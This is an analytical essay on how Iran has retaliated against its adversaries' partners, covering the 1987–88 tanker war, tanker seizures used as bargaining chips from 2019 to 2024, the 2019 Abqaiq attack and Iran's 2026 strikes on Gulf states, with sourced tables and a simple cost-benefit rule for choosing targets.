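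Kuwait had a strong reason to refuse. The Gulf monarchies regarded Iraq as a buffer against Iran, and Armacost expected Iran to intimidate the others the same way if it worked on Kuwait. Giving in would have eased the pressure on Kuwait's tankers but left the country more vulnerable to the next demand, so Kuwait looked for a protector instead.

### How Kuwait brought in the United States

Late in 1986 Kuwait approached both superpowers. The Soviet Union agreed quickly and chartered three tankers to Kuwait, which gave the Americans a new reason to help. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Bars Soviet or Iran Control of Gulf*, officials told Congress that they wanted to prevent an Iranian victory in the war and minimize Soviet influence in the region. Kuwait preferred to work mainly with Washington but insisted on keeping the Soviet charters, because it wanted as many permanent members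 of the UN Security Council as possible to have forces in the area.

American law did not let the navy defend foreign-flagged ships, so in March 1987 the Reagan administration offered to put 11 Kuwaiti tankers under the American flag, with new names and American captains. Reflagging made Iran's strategy much riskier, because a strike on one of these tankers, which had been unlikely to bring severe counter-retaliation, was now an attack on the United States.

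Iraq caused the first heavy American losses. On May 17, 1987, an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS *Stark*, apparently by mistake, and killed 37 sailors. The United States accepted an apology and sent more ships to the Gulf, mainly to protect Kuwait's trade from Iran. The attack did not make Iraq an enemy, which suggests that Iran had already pushed the United States far toward Iraq's side, though hostility between the United States and Iran dated back to the 1979 revolution.

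American officials disagreed about whether Iran would challenge the escorts. Armacost said that an attack on American-flagged ships would be foolhardy and that Iran had so far been prudent at sea. In a special estimate that June, intelligence analysts predicted that Iran would start with terrorism and attacks on unescorted ships, and would eventually attack an escorted one if these failed. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the analysts were speculating about the worst case.

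The first convoy set out in late July, with five warships guarding two tankers. The night before it was due to pass the Iranian island of Farsi, Revolutionary Guards in small boats laid a line of mines across the deep-water channel. On July 24 the supertanker *Bridgeton* struck one. It was large enough to sail on to Kuwait with a hole in its hull, and its escorts followed in its wake, apparently using it to clear a path through any other mines. Reagan's advisers considered a reprisal but decided against it because the damage was limited, nobody was hurt and they could not treat the incident as a clear-cut attack.

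No later convoy suffered damage, but the escorts covered only a small part of Kuwait's trade. The 11 reflagged ships carried mostly refined products and liquefied gas, and Kuwait still exported most of its crude on other vessels. In December Iran attacked three neutral crude carriers, putting some of Kuwait's deliveries at risk.

Iran carried out 41 attacks in the first eight months of 1987 and 50 in the last four, after the convoys had begun. Iraq's attacks rose almost as steeply, from 40 to 48, and Iran generally attacked in response to Iraq, so the increase in Iran's attacks may not be the displacement onto unprotected targets that Powell and Bier predict. The escorts may have affected Iran's choice of ships more than the number it attacked.

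### The August truce and the April battle

The pressure on shipping once produced roughly the result Iran wanted. London and Washington believed that Iran would stop attacking ships if Iraq did, so they pressed Iraq to stop, directly and through its Gulf supporters. Iraq reluctantly agreed, and both sides stopped attacking ships for much of August 1987. Iraq resumed its attacks on August 29, and Iran followed two days later.

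Harm to partner states could thus restrain the attacker, but only for a few weeks. Iraq did not want the lull to last, because attacks on ships kept other governments interested in ending the war. Iran's retaliation served the same purpose for Iraq. Each damaged neutral tanker gave outside powers another reason to keep their navies in the Gulf, where they hindered Iran much more than Iraq.

Iran then tried several ways of responding to the Americans. In September 1987 U.S. helicopters caught one of its ships, the *Iran Ajr*, laying mines at night. On October 16 a Silkworm, a large Chinese-designed anti-ship missile, hit the reflagged tanker *Sea Isle City* off Kuwait, injuring 18 people and blinding the American captain. Three days later American destroyers shelled two Iranian oil platforms. Reagan had chosen only one of six possible targets, and he added a warning that gave the people on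 the platforms 20 minutes to leave.

American leaders wanted to deter Iran without provoking it to escalate. British officials reported that some in Washington doubted this was possible and thought only a threat to Iran's ability to fight Iraq would deter Iran. The administration remained very reluctant to strike the Iranian mainland.

On April 14, 1988, the frigate USS *Samuel B. Roberts* hit a mine that broke its keel and almost sank it. The American commander in the Gulf proposed destroying the Iranian naval headquarters at Bandar Abbas and mining the port. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci wanted little more than an attack on a couple of platforms, with no loss of life, while Crowe argued for sinking a ship. On April 18, in Operation Praying Mantis, American forces destroyed two platforms and sank a patrol boat and the frigate *Sahand*. At least 60 Iranian sailors died on the two ships.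 A single bomb crippled the *Sabalan*, and Carlucci then called off further attacks. Two American airmen died when their helicopter crashed; the wreckage showed no sign of battle damage.

Iran hit targets elsewhere even during the battle. After the first attacks on the platforms, it sent speedboats into the southern Gulf, where they damaged an American-flagged supply ship, a British-owned tanker and a Panamanian-flagged oil rig.

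The legal case for the American attacks was weaker than the US government believed. According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 6 November 2003* (2003), the United States had not proved that Iran fired the missile at the *Sea Isle City*. The court also found the evidence inconclusive on whether Iran had laid the mine that hit the *Roberts*.

The American entry's contribution to Iran's defeat is harder to establish. Mobley concludes that the reprisals did not break Iran's will to attack merchant ships, and that Iran accepted a ceasefire in the summer of 1988 because of Iraqi victories on land and falling support for the war at home. But Cox notes that Iraq launched a major offensive on the same day as Praying Mantis and retook the al-Faw Peninsula, which gave Iran more reason to think the United States had sided with Iraq. In July the crew of the cruiser USS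 *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a hostile aircraft and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. Cox thinks the shootdown contributed significantly to the end of the war.

Iran's campaign against Kuwait failed to make Kuwait abandon Iraq. It also left Iran fighting a navy it could not beat at sea while it was losing on land. If Iran had spared the ships of Iraq's supporters, it would have had no good way to answer the attacks on its own exports, but Kuwait would have had much less reason to ask for help.

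### Why a captured ship suits bargaining

Since 2019 the United States and its allies have been confiscating cargoes of Iranian oil. Arab News' *Greek shipper pleads guilty to smuggling Iranian crude oil* explains that the 2015 nuclear agreement had allowed Iran to sell its oil, and that American sanctions returned when the agreement collapsed. Bombs damaged several tankers near the Strait of Hormuz in May and June 2019, and Washington blamed Iran. But when Iran lost a ship or a cargo, it usually responded by seizing one that belonged to someone else.

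Seizing a tanker gives the two governments something to negotiate over, because Iran can return the ship in working order. No agreement could have undone the sinking of the *Sahand* or the deaths among its crew. Seizure also maintains pressure, since the ship costs its owner money for as long as Iran holds it, and Iran can end that cost as soon as it gets what it wants. A missile does its damage at once, after which the retaliator can only threaten to fire another.

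Few people get hurt in tanker seizures, which makes it easier for the other government to wait and talk. In 2019 armed commandos slid down ropes from a helicopter to seize a British tanker. In 2022 Iran held two Greek ships and 49 seafarers, but Lloyd's List reported that the shipping companies later replaced the crews and most of the original sailors went home. Iran kept the ships to bargain with and reduced the risk of a death that might have provoked a military response.

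A seized ship is also a natural match for another seized ship or its cargo. Each government can present its seizure as law enforcement and the later release as a court decision or a friendly gesture, so neither has to admit that it gave in.

An exchange still requires each side to value what it would get back more than what it holds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a confiscated cargo is worth 10 to Iran and that the captured tanker, which Iran would find hard to use or sell, is worth 2. The other government values the tanker at 8 and the cargo, including the satisfaction of enforcing sanctions, at 3. A swap leaves Iran better off by 8 and the other government by 5. Now suppose that a third government holds the cargo, cares more about sanctions, and values keeping the cargo at 6. If the tanker flies another country's flag, the third government may value its release at only 2, because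 others bear most of the harm from its loss. A swap would then leave the third government worse off by 4, so it will refuse even if Iran holds the tanker for years.

### Which seizures won a release

Iran responded to four incidents between 2019 and 2024 by seizing ships. In the first two it recovered what it had lost.

| What Iran was answering | Ship or ships it took | Ground it gave | Outcome |
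|---|---|---|---|
| Detention of the *Grace 1* off Gibraltar, July 4, 2019 | *Stena Impero*, July 19, 2019 | Collision with a fishing boat; also "reciprocal action" | *Grace 1* released in August, *Stena Impero* in September |
| Confiscation of oil from the *Lana* off Greece, spring 2022 | *Delta Poseidon* and *Prudent Warrior*, May 27, 2022 | Unspecified violations | Oil returned in July, all three ships free to sail in November |
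| American seizure of the *Suez Rajan*'s cargo, April 2023 | *Advantage Sweet*, April 27, 2023 | Collision with an Iranian boat | Oil not returned; Iran took the ship's cargo and released the ship in July 2024 |
| The same cargo | *St Nikolas*, January 11, 2024 | Court order over the American seizure | Oil not returned |
| Strike on Iran's consulate in Damascus, April 1, 2024 | *MSC Aries*, April 13, 2024 | Breach of maritime law and links to Israel | Crew members released, no known concession |

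In 2019, Gibraltar, a British territory, detained the *Grace 1*, which was suspected of carrying 2.1 million barrels of oil to Syria in breach of European Union sanctions. Iran announced its response in advance. The day after the detention, a Revolutionary Guards commander wrote that Iran should seize a British tanker if Britain did not release the ship, according to DW's *Iran threatens to seize UK ship over Gibraltar incident* (2019). On July 16, Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, promised a response at "an appropriate time and place," as Iran International's *Khamenei* reported. Three days later, Iran seized the *Stena Impero* in the Strait of Hormuz.

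Iranian officials gave two incompatible explanations for the seizure. They said the tanker had collided with a fishing boat, but a spokesman for Iran's Guardian Council defended the seizure as a lawful reply to the loss of the *Grace 1* (South China Morning Post, *Iran says it seized British oil tanker Stena Impero*). Both governments later denied trading one ship for the other. Britain's Foreign & Commonwealth Office rejected any "comparison or linkage" between the two cases (*Grace 1*, 2019), and an Iranian spokesman quoted by Argus Media said much the same.

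Gibraltar had an independent reason to release the ship. The Government of Gibraltar's *Chief Minister's Statement on the release of The Grace 1* (2019) says Iran promised in writing on August 13 that the ship would not go to any buyer under European sanctions, and that this removed the legal basis for holding it. The chief minister had met Iranian officials in London on July 19, the day of the Iranian seizure, so the two sides had probably arranged to talk before Iran had anything to exchange. Gibraltar released the *Grace 1* on August 15, although the United States had asked it to begin new proceedings against the ship.

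Iran held the *Stena Impero* for six more weeks. In September the Foreign & Commonwealth Office said in *Foreign Secretary condemns Iran over the Adrian Darya 1 oil tanker* that Iran had broken its promise and transferred the oil to Syria. The *Stena Impero* was free by September 27, when the Foreign & Commonwealth Office again condemned its capture as unlawful. Iran had released it after recovering its own ship and delivering the cargo. That sequence fits an exchange, but it would also fit a legal settlement that Iran's seizure only sped up.

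The evidence is stronger for 2022. In April, Greece detained an Iranian tanker, the *Lana*, and the United States arranged to confiscate its oil. Iranian forces seized two Greek tankers on May 27. Argus Media's *Greek court overturns US crude seizure* reports that Iran's embassy in Athens then announced that a Greek appeals court had overturned the confiscation and that Iran would recover the whole cargo, including the part already aboard another tanker for shipment to the United States.

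The Maritime Executive's *Iran Releases Two Greek Tankers Detained for Nearly Six Months* reports that Iran got its oil back in July but kept the two Greek tankers until November. By then the *Lana* was free to leave but had remained in Greek waters. All three ships sailed at about the same time, although Greece had denied for months that it was negotiating a trade. TradeWinds called the two tankers a "bargaining chip" and, citing the Greek shipping ministry, reported a final agreement in Tehran to exchange them for the *Lana*. The timing suggests that Iran held the tankers as security until the arrangement was complete.

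Greece was well placed to make that deal. The Iranian oil was in its waters, the captured ships flew its flag, and shipping is a major Greek industry. Greek courts could also reverse the confiscation before the oil was delivered to the United States. The deal meant that the United States lost a cargo it wanted, but it was Greece that Iran's retaliation had harmed.

In 2023 the United States obtained 980,000 barrels of Iranian oil without leaving a foreign government in control of the cargo. The tanker's operator, Empire Navigation, agreed to carry the oil to the United States for seizure, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Empire Navigation Inc. and Suez Rajan Limited*. The company that owned the ship pleaded guilty on April 19 and paid a fine of almost $2.5 million. Eight days later Iran seized the *Advantage Sweet*, a Marshall Islands–flagged tanker carrying Kuwaiti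 crude to the United States for Chevron.

This was close to the unfavorable case in the invented example. The United States held the oil and cared a great deal about enforcing its sanctions, while the ship belonged to a foreign owner. Washington did not return the cargo, so Iran settled for compensation instead of an exchange. In March 2024 Iran said that a court had ordered it to confiscate the oil aboard the *Advantage Sweet*, and it released the ship in July.

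The *St Nikolas*, which Iran seized in January 2024, was a more specific target. It was the *Suez Rajan* under a new name, and Empire Navigation still operated it. By then workers had unloaded the disputed Iranian oil in Texas, so Iran had little chance of recovering it. But Iran could still punish the company for cooperating with American prosecutors and warn other shipowners against doing the same. Such warnings seem to have worked. Companies with business in the Gulf had been afraid to handle the Iranian oil, so it had waited off the Texas coast for much of the summer of 2023. Iran may therefore have gained some deterrence even from seizures that did not secure a release.

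The *MSC Aries* offered the least scope for a trade. Iran seized the Portuguese-flagged container ship, which had links to an Israeli businessman, twelve days after an air strike on its consulate in Damascus killed several senior officers. Iran blamed Israel for the strike. Israel held no comparable ship or cargo to return, and no exchange could bring back the officers. Iran's main response came hours after the seizure, when it launched more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel. Within weeks, Iran began releasing crew members but kept the ship.

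## The 2019 attack on the Saudi oil plants at Abqaiq and Khurais

Iran was already in a much larger dispute with the United States over oil when it seized the *Stena Impero* in July 2019. President Donald Trump had left the nuclear agreement in May 2018 and restored the sanctions the agreement had lifted. In May 2019 he tried to end all Iranian oil exports by refusing to renew the waivers that had let a few countries keep buying. In December a United Nations official told the Security Council that both steps could impede the agreement.

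The American pressure was economic, and Iran had no comparable economic weapon. Over the next four months, attacks hit oil targets that belonged mostly to America's partners in the Gulf. The attacks culminated on September 14, when drones and cruise missiles briefly cut Saudi Arabia's oil production by more than half.

### From anchored tankers to oil fields

On May 12, explosions tore holes in four tankers, two Saudi, one Norwegian and one Emirati, off the port of Fujairah in the United Arab Emirates. Divers had probably attached limpet mines to the hulls beside the engine rooms, according to *Initial report on the oil tanker attacks off the port of Fujairah* (2019), by Norway, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The investigators thought this placement was consistent with an intention to disable the ships without sinking them or spilling their oil. The saboteurs had picked the four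 from almost 200 vessels at anchor, according to the three countries' UN missions in *United Arab Emirates, Norway, Saudi Arabia Brief UN Security Council*. The three governments concluded that a state was most likely responsible but did not name one. Radio Farda's *Saudi Arabia, U.A.E., Norway At UN Blame 'State Actor'* reports that Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and the United States nevertheless accused Iran or its agents, and that nobody was hurt in the attacks.

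Fujairah lies outside the Strait of Hormuz, and a pipeline lets the Emirates export oil from there without using the strait. Two days after the bombings, drones struck two pumping stations on the pipeline that lets Saudi Arabia bypass the strait by sending crude west to the Red Sea. Whoever chose these targets may have wanted to show Gulf exporters that they would have no safe alternative if Iran closed the strait.

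Two more tankers suffered explosions in the Gulf of Oman in June, and the United States blamed Iran for those too (Bloomberg, *UN Security Council Gets New Report on May 12 Tanker Attacks*). Insurance premiums for ships in the area rose sharply (Splash247, *Official report confirms limpet mines were used in Fujairah tanker attacks*).

On June 20 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. Trump approved air strikes in response but called them off at the last moment, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. In August the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement at war with a Saudi-led coalition in Yemen, said they had attacked the Saudi oil field at Shaybah with ten drones. The damage was limited. By September Iran had good reason to think that the United States would not respond with air strikes to attacks on oil facilities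 and equipment if no Americans were killed.

### Why one plant mattered so much

Saudi crude comes from many wells, but most of it passed through the plant at Abqaiq on its way to customers. Oil straight from the ground contains dissolved gas and poisonous hydrogen sulfide, which make it unsafe to load on a tanker. The Congressional Research Service's *Attacks on Saudi Oil Facilities* explains that the plant separates out the gas and then "stabilizes" the crude, removing the hydrogen sulfide and making the oil less volatile. Abqaiq could process 7 million barrels a day, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Saudi Arabia crude oil production outage affects global crude oil and gasoline* (2019). That was about 7 percent of the world's crude production capacity and 70 percent of what Saudi Arabia was then producing. An enemy would have needed to hit a huge number of wells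 to do the same damage.

The most detailed public account of the attack is an annex to the UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Yemen* (2020). Cruise missiles began hitting Khurais, a large oil field with its own processing plant, at 3:31 in the morning. Drones reached Abqaiq ten minutes later, and both attacks were over before four o'clock. The panel counted at least 18 drones and seven missiles, and three of the missiles crashed in the desert. Earlier attacks on the Saudi oil industry had caused no significant loss of production, and their effect had been mostly psychological.

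Saudi Arabia had spent heavily on air defense, but its Patriot batteries were built mainly to stop aircraft and ballistic missiles. Small drones and cruise missiles fly low, so radar may not pick them up until they are close. Abqaiq is about 1,200 kilometers from Houthi territory, near or beyond the range of any weapon the Houthis were known to have. The panel thought it likely that neither the government nor Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, had seriously expected an air attack from Yemen. The plant had short-range defenses nearby when the panel visited a week later, but the drones and missiles had come from the north, and Yemen is to the south. A site with expensive defenses can therefore still have a low d, the chance of stopping a particular attack.

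### A very large loss that lasted for days

Saudi production fell overnight by 5.7 million barrels a day, from 9.8 million to about 4.1 million. The loss was about 5 percent of world supply, and a Reuters story carried by BOE Report called it the largest single supply disruption in half a century. Oil prices rose by as much as 20 percent on Monday, September 16, and both main crude benchmarks closed with their largest one-day gains in a decade.

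The harm to oil importers depended on how long the repairs would take. In August Saudi Arabia had produced 9.9 million barrels a day and exported 6.7 million, so about 3.2 million stayed in the country. If domestic use had not changed, the attack would have left only about 1 million barrels a day of new production for export. But the kingdom also had nearly 180 million barrels in storage, enough to replace the whole loss for about 32 days if every barrel was usable. The shortage abroad would therefore have been slight if the outage lasted two or three weeks, but severe if it lasted several months.

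The repairs took about two weeks. By Tuesday Abqaiq was processing 2 million barrels a day again, and prices fell on the news. Aramco kept its customers supplied from storage and from other fields, although it told some Asian refiners that their deliveries would change. Production was back to its earlier level by the end of the month, according to S&P Global Platts' *Saudi Arabia reports 660,000 b/d impact in Sep from oil attacks* (2019).

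Estimates of the total loss differ. Average production in September was 660,000 barrels a day lower than in August, according to Saudi Arabia's official figures. It was 1.28 million lower according to the outside sources used by OPEC, the oil exporters' organization (Deulgaonkar, 2019, *OPEC output falls as Saudi production hits lowest in September*). Over 30 days, these figures imply a loss of 20 million to 38 million barrels. If the full outage had lasted until the end of September, the loss would have been 97 million barrels.

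*IEA Cuts Crude Demand Growth Forecast as Supply Continues Outpacing Demand* (Ausick, 2019) reported that by October the price of Brent crude, the main international benchmark, was about $2 a barrel below its level just before the attack. OPEC attributed this partly to a weakening world economy. Unplanned outages outside OPEC were also low. EIA found that they had fallen in August to 64,000 barrels a day, the lowest since it began tracking them in 2011. Iran's opponents benefited from a well-supplied market, as they had in the tanker war of the 1980s, and the same attack in a year of shortage could have done far more harm.

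Little of the harm reached American voters, because the rise in oil prices was gone within weeks. The EIA's rule of thumb is that a lasting $1 rise in the price of a barrel adds about 2.4 cents to a gallon of fuel. Brent had closed near $60 before the attack, so a lasting 20 percent rise would have added about 29 cents to the $2.55 price of a gallon of gasoline, enough for American drivers to notice.

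### Whether Saudi Arabia was the attacker or a partner

The Houthis claimed responsibility within hours and said they had used ten drones. If that was true, they were retaliating directly against Saudi Arabia, which led the coalition that was bombing Yemen. The attack was horizontal escalation against a partner only if Iran was responsible, because Iran would then have been retaliating for American sanctions by striking a partner of the United States.

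The UN panel concluded that the Houthis had not launched the attack. It calculated that the drones could fly at most 900 kilometers and the missiles about 800, not far enough to reach either plant from Houthi territory. The panel did not blame Iran, according to *U.N. Report*, published by The Iran Primer, a website of the United States Institute of Peace. American officials believed the weapons had come from southwestern Iran. A Saudi military spokesman called the attack "unquestionably sponsored by Iran" but said his government was still trying to establish the launch point, according to a timeline on the same website.

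In December 2019, UN officials could not confirm where the weapons came from. The following June, the UN Secretary-General's *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2020) concluded that the missiles and drones, or parts of them, were of Iranian origin. According to Crisis Group, Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, responded that the United States had coerced the UN into relying on forged documents. The weapons' origin does not prove who fired them, but the Lowy Institute argued soon after the attack that even if the Houthis had carried it out, they would hardly have taken such a risk without Tehran's tacit approval. No other government had both these weapons and an obvious motive, so Iranian responsibility is by far the most likely explanation.

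Reuters later published an account of how Iran's leaders chose the target, which Gulf News reprinted as *Inside Iran's plot to attack Saudi Arabia*. It relied on three officials familiar with the meetings and a fourth person close to Iran's decision making. They said that senior commanders met in May to discuss how to punish the United States for the sanctions, and that some wanted to hit American bases. The group also considered a Saudi seaport and an airport. It dropped these ideas because mass casualties could provoke fierce American retaliation and embolden Israel. Attacking the Saudi oil plants would make headlines, cause economic damage and send a message to Washington at less risk. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, reportedly approved the plan on condition that it hit no civilians and no Americans.

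Iran's mission to the United Nations denied all of this, including that the meetings took place, and Reuters could not confirm its sources' account with Iran's leaders. The account fits the attack, which struck machinery before dawn and is not known to have killed anyone. The choice of target also closely resembles what the rule (1 − d) × V − R would produce. The American bases probably had the highest V on the list, but the commanders reportedly rejected them because R was too high.

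Secrecy helped keep R low, but it made the attack less useful for coercion. Iran could discuss terms for releasing the *Stena Impero* because it had seized the ship openly, but while it denied attacking any oil plants, it could not offer to stop in return for sanctions relief. The day after the attack, Zarif wrote that blaming Iran would not end the disaster in Yemen, but that accepting Iran's 2015 peace proposal might. He was pressing Riyadh over a different war and asked Washington for nothing related to oil.

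### No American strike and no sanctions relief

Secretary of State Mike Pompeo called the attack an "act of war." Trump promised a substantial increase in sanctions, and American officials told Reuters that the United States had also carried out cyber attacks on Iran. On October 11 the administration said it would send fighter jets, missile defenses and 2,800 more troops to Saudi Arabia, but it did not bomb Iran.

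Ali Vaez, an Iran specialist at the International Crisis Group, told Reuters that Iran seemed to have calculated that Trump would not risk destabilizing the region for the sake of Saudi oil. Zarif had also threatened "all-out war" in response to any American or Saudi strike. The quick repairs probably made restraint easier, since months of expensive gasoline would have put more pressure on Trump to act.

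The United States may have held back in September mainly because the attack killed no Americans. That December a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor, and the United States blamed a militia backed by Iran. American air strikes on the militia followed, then a riot at the US embassy in Baghdad. A week after the rocket attack, an American drone killed Qasem Soleimani, the commander of Iran's foreign operations. According to Vaez, Iranian hardliners had come to see Trump as a "Twitter tiger" who could be challenged at little risk. If they thought the lack of a strike in September confirmed this, they generalized too far from an attack that killed no Americans.

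The attack failed as an attempt to coerce the United States. Khamenei ruled out talks with Washington three days afterward, so Iran made no immediate effort to use the attack to negotiate a deal. Nine months later, the UN Secretary-General reported that all the restored American sanctions remained in force and that Washington was still refusing to renew the oil waivers. Pape interprets Iran's later strikes as making it harder for Gulf states to host American forces, but this does not fit the immediate result in 2019, when Saudi Arabia ended up hosting more of them.

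Iran may have wanted something less ambitious. One of Reuters' sources said the idea was "to display Iran's deep access and military capabilities." The attack did that, but almost any successful attack would have.

### Whether the attack changed Saudi policy

The case that the attack worked is stronger in the Gulf. Saudi Arabia and its neighbors had watched the United States decline to retaliate for the worst attack on the region's oil industry since 1991, and they had reason to wonder how much it would protect them. Within days the Houthis offered to stop their attacks on Saudi Arabia. The UN panel found that both sides broadly kept to the ceasefire and were talking by the end of the year. Iraqi and Pakistani officials also said that Saudi leaders had asked them to help calm relations with Iran, although the Saudi government denied sending Iran any messages. After Soleimani's death, Iraq's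 prime minister said that the general had been bringing Iran's reply to a Saudi message.

Some of this diplomacy began before the attack, and most of it came long afterward:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Summer 2019 | The Emirates withdraw most of their forces from Yemen's west coast and send coast guard officials to Tehran |
| September 2019 | Attack on Abqaiq and Khurais, followed by the Houthi ceasefire offer |
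| Late 2019 | Reported Saudi messages to Iran through other governments |
| November 2020 | Joe Biden wins the American presidency after promising a harder line on Saudi Arabia |
| April 2021 | Saudi and Iranian officials begin direct talks in Baghdad |
| March and April 2022 | Houthis attack an oil depot in Jeddah; a truce in Yemen follows |
| March 2023 | Saudi Arabia and Iran agree in Beijing to restore diplomatic relations |

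The indirect contacts of late 2019 are the best evidence for the attack's influence. They came within weeks of it, well before Biden's election, so the change of president cannot explain them. The Emirati visit to Tehran came before the Abqaiq attack but after the Fujairah bombings, and may have been a response to those bombings.

The later steps are harder to credit to the attack. Direct talks began 19 months later, after Biden had ended American support for the coalition's offensive operations in Yemen. Saudi Arabia had failed to win that war and wanted a way out, so it had a reason to talk to Iran, the Houthis' main backer, even without the attack. The truce of 2022 came days after the attack on Jeddah, so Abqaiq alone had evidently not been enough to end the war. The Saudi government also wanted a calmer region to attract foreign investment, and China was willing to host the final negotiations.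 The Abqaiq attack probably led Saudi Arabia to open contacts with Iran sooner than it otherwise would have, but relations might well have recovered by 2023 without it.

Even on the generous reading, Iran gained something from Saudi Arabia but nothing from the United States. Saudi Arabia accepted American air defenses, and there is little sign that it urged Washington to lift the oil sanctions. Its restored relations with Iran did not protect it for long. Abqaiq came under attack again in July 2026, and by October the Houthis had renewed their own attacks on the kingdom. *The Houthis' Saudi attacks are 'unprecedented'* (Blum 2026) reported that the United States was doing little in response.

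## Iran's strikes on the Gulf states in the war of 2026

In June 2025 the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, joining a war that Israel had begun nine days earlier. Iran responded the next evening, after giving warning, by firing 14 missiles at Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar, the largest American base in the region. Qatar said its defenses stopped 13 of them, while Iran claimed six hits. The missiles caused no casualties, and a ceasefire soon followed. A few days before the strike, ACLED (2025), which tracks political violence, had described Iran as saving some missiles for deterrence and avoiding direct escalation with the United States.

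On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, on a much larger scale, and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, along with many senior commanders. Within hours Iran launched hundreds of missiles and drones at Israel and at states across the region. Pape counts targets in at least nine countries, most of which host American forces. Debris from an intercepted drone set fire to a hotel on the Dubai waterfront. On March 2, after a drone attack, Qatar stopped producing liquefied natural gas at its main plant. Two weeks later, ACLED (2026) had recorded at least 11 deaths in Kuwait and seven in the United Arab Emirates.

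### Why Iran did not hold back again

Iran had much more to lose by escalating in June 2025 than in February 2026. In June, the Americans had bombed the nuclear sites in a single night and seemed ready to stop, so a mass attack on the Gulf would have started a war that Iran could still avoid. By the afternoon of February 28, that war was under way. This lowered R in the rule for choosing a target, (1 − d) × V − R, because an attacker already bombing heavily has less to add.

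Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large attack on the Gulf would do 40 units of harm if it got through, that defenses would stop it 30 percent of the time, and that a full American air campaign would do 60 units of harm to Iran. The attack's expected harm is then 70 percent of 40, or 28. In June 2025 the attack would have provoked the whole campaign, so its value to Iran was 28 − 60 = −32. In February 2026, if the United States was going to inflict 50 of the 60 units anyway, the attack added only 10, so its value was 28 − 10 = 18.

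The killing of Khamenei gave Iran another motive. Pape argues that a government that survives the loss of its leader has to show quickly that it still functions, and that widening the war is a way to do so. The killing also removed the man who had reportedly approved the 2019 attack on Saudi oil plants only on condition that it hit no civilians or Americans. But Iran responded so quickly, and in so many countries, that it had probably planned the response while he was alive.

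Restraint had also failed to protect Iran, which faced a far bigger attack eight months after its limited reply at Al Udeid. In *Will Iran Turn Into a Forever War?*, Takeyh (2026) suggests that Trump expected an easy victory because, in January, American forces had removed Venezuela's president and Iran's government had been shaken by an uprising before crushing it. Takeyh writes that the new leaders in Tehran saw the war as a matter of life or death.

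Distance helps explain why so much of Iran's response fell on the Gulf. *83% of Iran-Linked Attacks Struck Arab States* (Jalal, 2026) counts at least 7,911 missiles and drones fired by Iran and its allies up to April 7. About 83 percent went toward Arab states and 17 percent toward Israel, and more than two-thirds were drones. Jalal concludes that this does not look like a campaign aimed mainly at Israel or even at the United States. But the American bases were in Arab states, and many of Iran's weapons could reach Kuwait or Bahrain but not Israel. The count therefore reflects the range of Iran's weapons as well as its intentions.

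### The course of the war up to December

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 28 | The United States and Israel attack Iran, which strikes back across the region |
| April 8 | A ceasefire begins |
| June 17 | Iran and the United States sign a memorandum of understanding |
| July | The ceasefire collapses; Kuwait and Bahrain attack Iran; Abqaiq comes under attack |
| Early August | Trump calls off a large attack on Iran |
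| Mid-September to mid-November | Iran does not attack Kuwait or Bahrain |
| November 13 | Iran resumes attacks on Bahrain |
| December 5 | The war continues, with less frequent strikes |

Reuters' *Iran threatens war 'beyond the region' if US attacks* reported in May that Iran's public terms included control of the Strait of Hormuz, compensation, an end to sanctions and the withdrawal of American troops from the area. Trump had rejected such terms before. The June memorandum brokered by Qatar and Pakistan provided for a 60-day ceasefire and the reopening of the strait, according to Sergie (2026), in *Iran presents US with roadmap to end the war*. It collapsed within weeks, and in September Iran proposed a similar plan.

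The July fighting spread well beyond the strait. On July 13, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked American facilities in Bahrain and Kuwait, destroyed radars in Oman and hit fuel tanks at an air base in Jordan, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran escalates attacks on US bases in Gulf states* (2026). By July 18, the United States had bombed Iranian military sites for seven nights in a row.

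In the fall, the United States blockaded Iran's ports and escorted other countries' tankers through the strait. Iran said its November attacks on American facilities in Bahrain were a response to surveillance drones and an attack on its communications towers. On November 17 Iran attacked an American radar installation in Bahrain, and a US fighter jet then struck a missile site on Iran's Qeshm Island. The next day Iran attacked Bahrain again, along with an American air base in Kuwait.

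Altman (2026), in *Tehran Widens Attacks On Gulf Nations After Latest U.S. Strike*, puts American losses since February at 23 dead and 868 wounded. An American official told him that the recent attacks had not hit any US facilities, and he notes that Iran has often made false claims of success.

### ACLED's count of attacks on infrastructure

The best public data on the rest of Iran's targets come from ACLED's *The Gulf's critical infrastructure presents a lasting vulnerability for Iran to exploit* (2026). Between February 28 and July 30, ACLED recorded 172 attacks by Iran, or by groups it backs in Iraq, on non-military infrastructure in the six states of the Gulf Cooperation Council. These made up about 18 percent of all Iranian attacks on land in the six states, which implies roughly 950 in total. The others hit military targets or targets ACLED could not specify.

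| Country | Attacks | Share | On energy sites | Caused damage | Feb. 28 to Apr. 8 | Apr. 9 to June 17 | From June 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 49 | 28% | 18 | 40 | 47 | 2 | 0 |
| Kuwait | 43 | 25% | 25 | 38 | 32 | 1 | 10 |
| Bahrain | 34 | 20% | 8 | 23 | 27 | 0 | 7 |
| Saudi Arabia | 27 | 16% | 22 | 8 | 26 | 0 | 1 |
| Qatar | 11 | 6% | 8 | 6 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Oman | 8 | 5% | 2 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
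| Total | 172 | 100% | 83 | 122 | 150 | 4 | 18 |

Energy sites, including power and desalination plants as well as oil and gas facilities, account for 48 percent of the attacks. Airports and ports account for 27 percent, and government and diplomatic buildings for 6 percent. Industrial plants, financial centers, residential towers and data centers make up the remaining 19 percent. ACLED's own tables differ slightly. One gives a total of 173, although its rows add up to 172, and extends the last period to July 31.

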